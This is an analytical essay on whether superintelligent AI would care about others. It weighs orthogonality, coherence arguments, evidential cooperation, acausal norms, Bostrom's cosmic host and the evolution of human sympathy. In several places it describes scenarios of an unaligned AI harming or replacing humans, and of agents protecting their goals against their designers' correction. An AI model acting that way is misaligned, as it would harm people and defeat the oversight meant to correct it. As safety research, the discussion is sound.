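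Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* denies that any argument could persuade every possible mind. He considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion of these, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. A mind is also a physical system, and for any system that says "yes" to an argument, there could be another that says "no" to the same argument.

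Some possible minds would reject arguments for benevolence, but the same is true of logic. Yudkowsky accepts that some possible minds would reject modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", and this does not make logic a matter of taste. However, a mind that rejected modus ponens could not design a bridge or conquer a planet, while nobody has shown that a mind without benevolence would be bad at engineering.

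According to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may have a common root, so that a mind could not easily lose one ability without damaging the other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung answers that a machine might understand morality better than anybody, and write the best papers on ethics, without wanting to act on what it understood. This shows that a mind can understand morality without being motivated to act on it, but it doesn't show how often minds that learn as Railton describes would lack that motivation. Railton himself allows that somebody could build a superintelligence without morality.

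Olle Häggström has pointed out a different route from intelligence to morality. Suppose that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a superintelligence could know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it (internalism). Then a superintelligence would have some motivation to be moral. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent did the same for internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

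Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and went on turning people into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this conclusion would not prevent the killing.

If Sidgwick's argument succeeded, the resulting concern would be much broader than Kant's, since Sidgwick counted every being that can feel pleasure or pain. But he wanted to maximize total well-being, and the total can rise when one set of beings replaces another. Suppose a planet supports eight billion people in each generation, each with a well-being of 10, for a total of 800 billion over ten generations. If an AI replaced them all at the start with the same number of digital minds, each with a well-being of 12, the total would be 960 billion. Even if the replacement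 caused each existing person 5 units of suffering, the total would be 920 billion, so the replacement would still be better by Sidgwick's principle. Most people who call themselves cosmopolitan would be appalled, because they want strange minds to live alongside the existing ones.

Human philosophers have reached milder conclusions of the same kind. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill accepts the total view. Peter Wolfendale notes in his review, *The Weight of Forever*, that one of MacAskill's surprising conclusions is that the human eradication of wild animal populations is probably a net gain, because the animals' lives must be so miserable on average. MacAskill insists that concern for the long-term future cannot justify violating individual rights. He argues that liberty promotes well-being, and that we should respect it anyway in case well-being isn't all that matters. A superintelligence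 that was certain of Sidgwick's principle could use only the first argument, and would drop that argument wherever liberty got in the way of well-being.

### One goal and many selves

Petersen, a philosopher, wrote his paper as devil's advocate against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he tried to rely on premises Bostrom already accepts. He begins with the difficulty of writing down a goal. An AI built to make paperclips would need to know whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation, or perfectly good clips that will never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips. Nobody could program every answer in advance, so the AI has to learn what its final goal is.

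It is hard to see how anything could guide an AI in correcting its final goal. If the AI corrects the goal by some standard, then that standard was its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. His answer is coherence, the requirement that an agent's goals fit with one another and with its beliefs. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide revision but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, an AI whose goal both required and prohibited very small paperclips would need some way to break the tie. This solution is not secure, and *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still lists the learning of final values among the philosophical problems facing anyone who wants to build safe AI this way.

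An agent's goals must also cohere over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Street develops the example with a character called Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, and she has to outwit a later self who will remember the plan. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to expect cooperation from its future selves. Bostrom accepts a similar idea, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it will get more of what it wants now if its later self still wants it.

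It isn't obvious what counts as a software agent's later self, because programs can copy themselves, merge and swap memories. Bostrom suggests that it might be better to tell such agents apart by the final goals they carry forward, which he calls teleological threads. Petersen argues that an AI would then see no deep difference between its own future self and a descendant that carried on its goal. He adds that the thread also goes back to the AI's designers, so finding out what they wanted is part of finding out its own goal. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would learn that its designers wanted clips that hold paper. Even if its designer built it to take revenge on a former boss, the AI would see that she, too, continued threads that run through other people, with no sharp lines between them. It would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that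 this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The backward step, deferring to one's predecessors, doesn't follow from the forward step of recruiting one's successors. An agent recruits successors because it wants its present goal achieved, which gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A woman who hopes her daughter will take over the vineyard need not become the nun her own mother wanted her to be. Bostrom's argument for protecting one's goals counts against deference, since a machine that already wants to make useless paperclips will get fewer of them if it listens to its designers. Blurring the boundaries between selves doesn't help either, because if shared goals join selves into a single thread, people with other goals are not part of it. Petersen answers that while an AI is still learning its goal, there is no settled fact about which thread it belongs to. The argument therefore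 works only if the AI stays unsure of its goal until it has considered everybody else's.

Coherence can also leave a strange goal unchanged. Street describes a version of Parfit's man whose odd evolutionary history makes him feel pain on Tuesdays without being distressed by it. His preferences on other days don't conflict with his preferences on Tuesdays, and Petersen concedes that he is coherent. Petersen thinks the man's real goal is to avoid, every day, the distress that pain normally causes.

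Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He admits that his argument fails for simple goals, such as maximizing the number of paperclips of a specified alloy and exact dimensions. If such a goal were enough to get a superintelligence running, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

If the argument works, the AI would care about people because people made it, so its concern would still depend on human history. A machine built by the Ant Queen's Horde would start with the Horde's goals. Petersen writes of coherence among all creatures' goals, but the AI gets to those goals through its makers, and it is not clear how much an alien species that had no part in making it would count. The AI might also inherit its makers' blind spots, such as a disregard for chickens.

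### Ends that must stay open to revision

*The Revenge of Reason* (Wolfendale 2026), a short account of the book of the same name, defends a conception of reason that suggests a superintelligence might not stay a paperclip maximizer for long, because it would have to be able to rethink its final goal. Wolfendale thinks the important thing about reason is the ability to revise the rules by which we think and live, and that a free agent must be able to revise any of its priorities, desires, principles and projects. He gives the example of a mathematical physicist who had always been the smartest person in the room, until another student immediately saw the solution to a problem he was struggling with. The physicist realized that he was not who he had thought he was, and felt free to work on the applied problems he found more interesting. Wolfendale denies that the physicist had uncovered a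 true self. He thinks people construct a self by deciding what to do about conflicts among their aims.

*Artificial reason*, Newson's (2026) review of the book, explains how this applies to machines. Wolfendale counts a system as autonomous only if it can choose which problems to solve, and he thinks current AIs cannot, because humans set their goals. But he thinks reasoning could run on any material, so an artificial general intelligence could be as autonomous as any human.

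The natural reply is Bostrom's point that agents tend to protect their goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will judge any change of goal by how many paperclips it would produce, and will nearly always reject it. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others can trust its promises, because it already wants to become compassionate, or to free the storage used by a goal that will hardly ever make a difference. He also grants that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

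Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise, than like a career. Dung also notes that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to pursue almost any reward, however pointless. Game-playing AIs have found exploits that let them collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung considers it an open question whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the general competence of a superintelligence.

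Wolfendale could reply that a system which never questions its goal is not a real superintelligence. That may be a sensible use of the word, but it doesn't reduce the danger. He accepts that a system can solve problems intelligently without being autonomous, and such a system might be powerful enough to do everything Bostrom fears.

The ability to revise one's ends also doesn't determine how one revises them, so an agent could use it to become crueller. Wolfendale tries to supply a direction by arguing, in a passage Newson quotes, that the only thing that matters necessarily is that something must matter, and that whoever we are, "we should care about the freedom of ourselves and others". Newson sees a paradox in this, since agents who can revise everything are then not free to give up freedom. If the principle can be revised like any other, an AI could revise it and stop caring about anyone.

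The step from concern for one's own freedom to concern for other people's has the least support. Wolfendale says that our capacity to understand and change ourselves depends partly on our doing so together. Newson replies that nothing in Wolfendale's account makes this dependence necessary, and that an opponent could treat it as one more natural obstacle to overcome. A superintelligence would be well placed to overcome it.

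An AI that accepted Wolfendale's conclusion might treat other artificial minds and intelligent aliens very well. It would do little for animals, which Wolfendale regards as clusters of instinctive drives. Newson notes that Wolfendale also argues against vegetarianism. Newson would prefer to treat autonomy as a continuum, and mentions theorists who find a minimal form of it in a slime mould moving towards glucose. Wolfendale describes his position as "surprisingly similar to utilitarianism". If the aim is to maximize freedom, an AI might replace hesitant, habit-bound creatures like us with freer ones, just as Sidgwick's principle would let it replace us with happier ones.

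### Goals that shift as intelligence grows

An AI's goals could depend partly on its intelligence without being fixed by it. Yudkowsky also states a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond computing how to achieve that goal. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects both this strong form and what she calls the diagonality thesis, a view suggested by the philosopher Nick Land's work, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not to make all agents' values the same.

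One of Taylor's reasons is that clever minds tend to acquire the tidy preferences of textbook decision theory, which weak minds cannot have because the calculations are too hard. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Goals also depend on a picture of the world. An agent that learns better physics may find that the things it cared about do not quite exist, and it must then decide what its goal means. Taylor suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal at around the human level of intelligence, and become a less natural category above it.

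She also doubts that we can always separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose an AI thinks that a region of space is equally likely to be inhabited or empty. Protecting the region is worth 10 to the AI if somebody lives there, mining it is worth 8 if nobody does, and every other outcome is worth 0. Protecting then has an expected value of 5 and mining 4. A second AI puts the chance of inhabitants at two thirds, but cares half as much about them, so protecting them is worth only 5. For this AI, protecting has an expected value of 10/3 and mining 8/3. Both AIs protect the region and prefer it to mining by the same ratio, so we cannot tell from the choice which of them cares more. Taylor infers that if intelligence affects beliefs, it probably affects values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and a defender of orthogonality can reply that values and beliefs may be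 separate inside the machine even if they are hard to tell apart from outside.

Taylor's symmetry argument comes closest to supporting concern for others. People who think hard about value often come to believe that they were treating like cases differently. Some decide, for example, that their identity doesn't depend on which atoms make up their bodies, or that a perfect copy of them on a computer would be conscious. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to notice more of these symmetries and adjust their values accordingly. This is close to Sidgwick's argument restated as a prediction, and it has a similar gap. A paperclip maximizer might stop favouring nearby paperclips over those in distant galaxies, and so become perfectly impartial among paperclips, without coming to care about others.

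The human evidence for such convergence is weak, partly because people who spend years on these puzzles may have been unusual to begin with. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also warns against reading too much into moral agreement today. People with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for many different goals, so people can agree on them without sharing final values.

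Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but she adds that it is unclear what question she is answering. She does not claim that superintelligences would be good. Wei Dai commented under the post that alignment seems as important as ever if mature superintelligences can end up with different values and we share, or ought to share, only some of those values.

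The changes in an AI's concepts that complicate the goal of making paperclips could also complicate the goal of being kind. A superintelligence that outgrows the concept of a paperclip may also outgrow the concept of a person, especially if it lives among programs that copy themselves and merge. If it had started out caring about other minds, it would then have to decide what it had been caring about.

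## Arguments from trade and cooperation between civilizations

An AI that no argument could persuade to care about others might still treat them well because it gained by doing so. Self-interest is enough to explain much of the decent behaviour between strangers, in shops and at borders. If the same incentives apply to any two minds, whatever they want, a paperclip maximizer could treat others tolerably well without anything like a human history.

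### Why ordinary trade leaves out the weak

Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, because each can specialize in the work for which it gives up the least other output. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it suggests that a superintelligence might keep buying human labour. But it only shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, and a much stronger party can also take what the weaker one owns. Suppose an AI earns 3 units a year by trading with a town. If it spent 10 units clearing the town and covered the land with its own machines, it would earn 50 a year. Trade wouldn't protect the townspeople, because the AI would gain more from using their land than from trading with them.

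The townspeople might protect themselves with threats. If they could wreck whatever the AI built on their land, it would gain nothing by clearing the town. The Ant Queen's Horde in Soares's parable offers to trade for a similar reason. But a weak agent has preferences and no power to reward or punish the agent that affects it, so it cannot trade or make threats. Chickens are weak agents relative to us, and people may become weak agents relative to a superintelligence.

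A stronger civilization could threaten an AI on its makers' behalf. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, an online post, proposes that humanity send other civilizations what we know about aligning AI, along with a promise that if we build an aligned superintelligence and later meet one that does not share its makers' values, we will "defect" against it. An AI that expected to meet such enforcers would have a reason to look after its makers. The post acknowledges that the plan may not be feasible. One difficulty is that somebody has to carry out the threat, perhaps sacrificing a great deal, for a species that may be long dead. The enforcers might do it because they care about that species, but then we would have to explain why they care. Or they might expect to gain by being the kind of civilization that keeps such promises.

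### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an attempt to explain how agents could gain by helping others who will never find out about it. Oesterheld (2017) introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extending what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the view that a player should cooperate with an opponent whose reasoning is similar enough to their own.

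*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) begins with a game against an exact copy of yourself. Each of you can press a button that gives you $1 or one that gives the other $2, and you will never interact again. Whatever your copy does, you end up $1 richer if you take the dollar than if you give. Under causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about, you should therefore take it. But your copy reasons exactly as you do, so you will each get $1 if you take and $2 if you give. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what you should expect to happen given that you choose it, you should therefore give. Philosophers still argue about which theory is right. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would make an AI considerate only if the AI followed evidential decision theory or something close to it.

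Helping can benefit you even if the other agent isn't an exact copy of you. Let c be what you lose by helping, b what you gain if the other agent helps you, and r the amount by which your choice to help raises the probability that the other agent helps too. Helping changes your expected payoff by r·b − c, so it benefits you when r·b is greater than c. In the game with the copy, r is 1, b is 2 and c is 1, so helping leaves you a dollar better off.

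Chi and Aldred expect r to shrink as the other agent becomes less like you. The table uses a more generous b of 3 and keeps c at 1. The values of r in the table are invented, since nobody has measured any.

| The other agent | r | r·b − c |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 1 | +2.00 |
| A copy that has lived apart from you for a year | 0.8 | +1.40 |
| A human stranger | 0.4 | +0.20 |
| An alien that evolved elsewhere | 0.1 | −0.70 |
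| An AI of unfamiliar design | 0.01 | −0.97 |

With these numbers, helping is no longer worthwhile once r falls to a third. With the unfamiliar AI, the benefit of helping would have to be more than a hundred times what the helper gives up. That may not be absurd, because a superintelligence that owned a galaxy would give up very little by sparing one inhabited planet. But it would still compare sparing the planet with every other way of using the same resources to please its distant partners.

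Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) matters because the universe is large and may be infinite. Even if nobody nearby resembles you, a vast number of agents elsewhere may make choices that are correlated with yours. You can't send them anything, but if you care what happens where they live, they can create things you value there while you create things they value here. An agent whose goals concern only its own surroundings has no reason to cooperate in this way.

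The agent you help doesn't have to be the one that helps you. In one of Chi and Aldred's examples, A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. None of them can repay its benefactor. If they know that they reason alike, A can expect to get $1 if it keeps and $7 if it gives, so A should give. By the same logic, an agent might help someone who can never help anybody, in the hope that stronger agents elsewhere are likewise helping it. This is the best argument ECL offers for helping the weak, but it is less persuasive to an agent that is sure nobody is stronger than itself.

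### What happens with a million agents

The rule that r·b must exceed c is misleading in a large population, because refusing to help is also evidence about what others do. Chi and Aldred imagine a million agents, 10,000 of whom, including you, share your values. The rest value things you are indifferent to, such as paperclips. Each agent can create $1 worth of what it values, or $3 worth spread evenly over what everybody values. Your choice raises the probability that other agents choose the same way, by 0.002 for each agent who shares your values and by 0.001 for each of the rest.

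If you keep to your own values, you get $1 directly and about $20 from like-minded agents who do the same, for a total of about $21. If you share, your values get one per cent of each sharer's $3, or three cents. Your own gift and those of like-minded agents add up to about 63 cents. The other 990,000 agents supply 990 more sharers on average, who are worth $29.70 to you. The total is about $30, so sharing is the better choice.

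Now suppose you have less influence over agents with other values. If the 0.001 falls to 0.0005, sharing brings in about $15.50, and at 0.0001 it brings in $3.60, while keeping still brings in $21. Keeping becomes the better choice when your influence over the others falls to about a third of your influence over agents like you. But if both kinds of influence fall to a tenth of their original values and the population grows a hundredfold, keeping brings in about $201 and sharing about $303. In a large enough universe, sharing can still bring in more even when r is tiny, provided r isn't much smaller for agents who want different things.

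That proviso is a serious problem for alien minds. The agents that think most like a given AI may well be other AIs with similar training and goals. Evolved creatures would differ from it in both goals and reasoning. Chi and Aldred reply that successful agents should converge on reasoning that works, whatever they want. Chi thinks our own influence over agents with different values is above the critical ratio, though they call the size of the ratio "highly contested."

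In *Implications of ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds), Lukas Finnveden guesses that a person's choices are at least a tenth as much evidence about the choices of people with different values as about the choices of people with the same values. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give the values of random aliens more than half the priority of our own, and he thinks our choices are less likely to be evidence about what misaligned AIs do. These are intuitions about how humans should act, and an AI deciding what to do about humans would have to make the same estimates from its own position.

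### Whom the bargain covers

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem among agents who are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances. He shows that all the cooperators must maximize the same weighted sum of their goals for the outcome to be efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. An agent with no final concern for others (e = 0 in the formula for the pebble-sorters) would then behave much as if e were positive.

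Bargaining would determine the weights. Treutlein suggests that the participants might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without a deal. This is a reasonable way to divide a surplus among participants, but it doesn't determine who can participate. Chi and Aldred say that, to a first approximation, the agents worth benefiting are the ones that also practise ECL. That rule might include a few human enthusiasts, but it would exclude chickens.

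A weak agent could still gain from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) if another participant already cared about weak agents. Finnveden suggests that an AI sympathetic to ECL might give humanity a utopia the size of the solar system instead of killing us. That would require some distant actors to want young civilizations preserved more than they want anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. If the AI's partners mostly wanted paperclips, ECL would give it another reason to take our planet apart.

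### Norms instead of deals

Acausal trade is trade between civilizations that cannot affect each other. Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems on the subject, expects it to produce something more like a society with norms than a market. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) points out that reasoning about other civilizations takes much less computation than simulating them, and that a civilization would do better to work out what a great many of them could agree on than to please one at a time. Critch therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for the usual example of acausal trade, in which one civilization simulates another and makes paperclips for it in return for happy animals.

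Critch uses a result called Payor's Lemma to show how civilizations could all keep a norm without each waiting for proof that the others will comply. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps the norm, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose we can prove that □(□x → x) → x, meaning that everyone keeps the norm if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would guarantee that they do. If x were provable, □x → x would be provable too, since x implies it, and by our supposition x would then hold. This proves □x → x. Since we have proved it, □(□x → x) also holds, and x follows by the supposition. The argument doesn't require any civilization to simulate another, and it involves no infinite regress.

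Critch thinks the most likely norms concern respect for boundaries such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side, so aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth. A norm like this would suit many weak agents well because it protects them without anyone needing to understand what is good for them.

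However, Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and warns readers not to expect a solution to AI safety. A reader reviewing the essay adds that an agent with little to fear from others would find the case for obedience less compelling. Other civilizations might not consider humans advanced enough to count, or might already see us as defectors because of how we treat animals. The reviewer also doubts that the argument extends far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Payor's Lemma shows that agents of a certain kind would cooperate, but it doesn't show that anyone will build them.

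Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, gives a method for guessing which norms different civilizations would share. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. For example, two friends who have to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't agreed on a place or time will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch asks whether a hugely varied population of intelligent beings would call stealing good or bad if each had to choose one and was trying to give the most common answer. It is easy to explain why a civilization needs stable expectations about who controls what, and hard to describe one that flourishes by praising theft. The beings can all see this difference and expect others to see it, so they should answer "bad".

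A civilization might forbid theft at home and encourage it abroad. Critch replies that it could still recognize the common answer to whether stealing is good or bad, since recognizing a norm is different from endorsing or following it. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that this question combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If we ask about them separately, the common answer may be "bad" for the first and "good" for the second. The objection is strong because the method depends on everybody finding the same question natural. Critch's definition of stealing also covers only victims capable of mutual coordination and leaves out stable predation. Under this definition, shepherds who shear and eat their sheep on a regular schedule do not steal from them, and an AI might come to regard people as shepherds regard sheep.

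### The cosmic host

Bostrom suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that norms of this kind may already exist. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, which might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be simulated.

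The host's members might share norms because advanced societies develop in similar directions, or because they predict one another's choices and adjust their own. Bostrom also allows that nearly all failures of alignment, in every civilization, might produce AIs with the same goal. He thinks we would have moral reasons to respect the host's norms, and also prudential ones, since the host may be able to affect things we care about. In one of his comparisons, all the other passengers in a train's sleeping compartment want the window open, and you should probably leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it.

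On this view, an AI might behave well without our teaching it how. A superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what the norms require and why one should comply, so Bostrom thinks we should try to build one that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and not too assertive. He expects superintelligences to comply if the reasons for doing so are prudential, but if the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on whether the AI has moral motives of its own. He adds that some prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty and so may disappear as a civilization learns more. For example, an AI has more reason to cooperate when it doesn't know whether it is the strongest agent around than when it knows that it is.

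Even a perfectly law-abiding cosmic citizen could give human interests little weight. Bostrom leaves open how the host weighs its members' wishes, and one of his examples gives more votes to more powerful civilizations. He also suggests that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings may be objectionable.

A critical post from 2026 breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. The first is that rationality is a useful guide to how aliens and superintelligences behave. Octopuses do well in their environment without building radio telescopes, and a capable alien might likewise have little use for the bargaining that decision theorists expect. The second is that some civilizations can coordinate on a cosmic scale. Messages between stars are so slow that most interactions might consist of a single move, and neighbours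 might be able to check each other's conduct only where their territories met. If one civilization were far stronger than the rest, its rules would amount to domination rather than norms.

The argument then assumes that these civilizations have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. They might prefer to hide from one another, or to sleep for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for efficient computing. Next, their preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons to comply, and the moral reasons would be weaker if the host included only a small part of the advanced civilizations that exist. Finally, a superintelligence must be able to discover what the host wants. Thinking alone may not reveal whether there is a host, so the AI might need evidence from astronomy. Someone who gave each assumption a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, would give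 all five together about 17 per cent. The post also reports how current language models responded to Bostrom's idea, which is covered under "Experiments on AI systems".

### Handing over the keys

In 2018, Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, would be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. He thought people had neglected the question of which AIs would be good successors, and his best guess was that no question in moral philosophy mattered more at the time.

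Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, when we could just as well compare them to corporations. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), which quotes his essay, objects that the opposite feeling often comes from a stereotype too, the paperclip maximizer. Comparing AIs to children or to paperclip maximizers gives us poor evidence about what an actual AI would want.

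Christiano then described a way of building an AI, though he admitted the method was implausible. We would simulate Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours. Then we would show its members the real world and give them control of it. To avoid empowering a vicious civilization, we would first test how it handled the same choice about a civilization it had simulated. It would pass only if it would hand over control rather than risk extinction and demanded the same of its successor. A civilization that would hand control to any successor would fail, because choosing it would be no better than choosing a successor at random.

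A selfish civilization could have a reason to take part. If others are running the same test, perhaps on us, being the kind of civilization that passes improves our prospects. This is close to the reasoning behind ECL, with the advantage that the tester can examine the other party before deciding. But commenters doubted that we could predict what aliens would do with real power, especially if the aliens guessed they were in a simulation and behaved well to get out.

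Even if the test worked, we would learn little from it about whether a mind without a human-like history could care about others. The simulated people would have evolved on a copy of Earth and built a civilization there, so their history would resemble ours far more than a trained neural network's does. Christiano regarded an unaligned good successor as a possible backup plan, but he still strongly preferred an aligned AI because it would leave people more time to think before doing anything irreversible.

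### Whether strategic respect is cosmopolitan

Strategic arguments for cooperation assume very little about an agent's past. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a "locust world", whose inhabitants have been shaped only by competition, and asked whether it would be as bleak as it sounds. Such agents might still be cooperative and truth-seeking, and might even appreciate beauty. Truth-seeking is the easiest of these to expect, because agents with accurate beliefs will tend to beat agents with false ones. Cooperation also benefits agents that can help or hurt one another. But it can also help them consume resources faster, and competition gives them no reason to spare weaker beings that can neither help nor hurt them.

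Cosmopolitan concern, as defined here, is a final value, so respect that rests on strategy alone does not count. Suppose an AI leaves the solar system to humanity for ECL reasons and later discovers that the universe is small and otherwise empty. There are no distant agents to influence, so it no longer has that reason to spare us. If it would then take the solar system apart, it never cared about us for our own sake.

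The case for the ECL agent is stronger than the case for the Horde. Unlike the Horde's reason for keeping the peace, the ECL agent's reason for helping does not depend on the other party's strength. The agent could therefore keep cooperating with a neighbour that had lost all its power, even where no one would ever know. To the neighbour, this would look very much like principle. Christiano was reluctant to say whether the golden rule is a value or a strategy. In the comments on his essay, he described it as an intuition that comes before that distinction, which he found murky.

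Defenders of strategic respect can also point out that human concern for others may have begun as strategy. Our ancestors plausibly gained by helping relatives and allies, and "What human evolution and history show" discusses how such advantages could have turned into feelings. If a strategic origin disqualified an AI's concern, it would disqualify ours too. This is a good reply to objections about origin, but the objection to the ECL agent is about what it wants now. People who learn that friendship evolved because it was useful do not usually drop friends who are no use to them, because they evolved to feel affection rather than to calculate each friend's usefulness. An AI that can calculate whether cooperation is useful in each case may never need affection.

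An AI that cooperated only when doing so served its goals might find this a disadvantage, because potential partners have reason to distrust an agent that will desert them when cooperation stops being useful. Bostrom allows that an agent might adopt a new final goal to make its promises believable. Critch expects that some beings follow a widespread norm as a means and others for its own sake, since evolution and discussion can turn one motive into the other. An AI that rewrote itself to value its partners for their own sake would have acquired real concern for others without a human-like history. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and the AI would have little reason to make its new concern broader than its partners required. This concern would include humans only if some of those partners cared about humans, or if the AI thought that it might one day be weak itself.

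## What human evolution and history show

Humans somehow went from cooperating for their own benefit to caring about others whether or not they benefit. Many people care about whales, prisoners in foreign jails and farm animals they will never meet, and would still care if they learnt that they could never get anything in return. Nobody has found another species that does this, so both sides of the dispute have tried to explain how it happened and work out whether it could happen again.

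### How people came to care

Kinship is modern biology's oldest explanation for why animals help each other. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry copies of it. In 1964 William Hamilton worked out that natural selection favours such help when r·b is greater than c, where c is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness (a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins). The inequality has the same form as the one for evidential cooperation, with shared genes in place of correlated choices. If the helper loses 1 and the relative gains 3, selection favours helping a full sister (1.5 is greater than 1) but not a first cousin (0.375 is less than 1). In the 1970s Paul Sherman found evidence of such favouritism among Belding's ground squirrels in California. A squirrel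 that gives the alarm when a predator approaches puts itself in danger, and females did so more often when they had close relatives nearby.

Animals also help non-relatives. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour this if the recipient is likely to help in return. Vampire bats, which starve after a few nights without blood, regurgitate meals for hungry companions. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson tested this sharing by withholding food from captive bats in turn. They reported in 2013 that the amount of food a bat had received from a companion was a better predictor of how much it gave that companion than kinship was.

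Both theories explain help that benefits the helper, which leaves out most help for weak agents. Yet people also help those who can't help them in return. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives someone money and lets them share as much of it as they like with a stranger who can do nothing in return. Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred such experiments in 2011 and found that people gave away 28 per cent on average. They may have been following habits they formed among neighbours who could return the favour. If so, the habits lead people to give even when they gain nothing by it.

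In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky suggests how this could have come about. A human brain is too complicated for another human to work out from scratch, so we predict people by making our own brains behave like theirs, which he calls empathy. Sympathy goes further, in that we feel pleased by their pleasure and hurt by their pain. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in all sorts of situations, even if she didn't evolve with a built-in definition of what the child wants. Yudkowsky thinks sympathy then spread from relatives to allies, because the most formidable human is usually the one with the most friends. Darwin had earlier argued that the social or maternal instincts were stronger than any other motive, according to an Association for Psychological Science cover story on compassion.

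An AI could predict people without sympathizing with them. It could build a separate model of a person, as an engineer models a car, and keep the feelings it models apart from its own motives. A paperclip maximizer that still depended on humans would learn what made them cooperative and might smile at them when that helped. But Yudkowsky allows that a significant fraction of evolved alien species might have sympathy, since it evolved once and could evolve again.

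Brain imaging gives this account some support. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned women while they or their partners received painful shocks, and some of the regions that respond to the unpleasantness of pain were active in both cases. This does not show that sympathy grew out of prediction, and researchers still argue about how much mirror neurons, which Yudkowsky's essay relies on, contribute to understanding others. In a second experiment, published in 2006, men's sympathy depended on what they thought of the sufferer. They showed less of this response when the person in pain had cheated in an earlier game.

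Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, includes that dependence in the mechanism he proposes. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, when you think of another person, your brain briefly stops attending to signals from your own body and treats whatever feeling remains as theirs. The circuit then produces pleasure or displeasure depending on whether your brain has classed the person as a friend or an enemy, so a friend's pain feels bad and an enemy's feels good. Either feeling is stronger if the person seems important.

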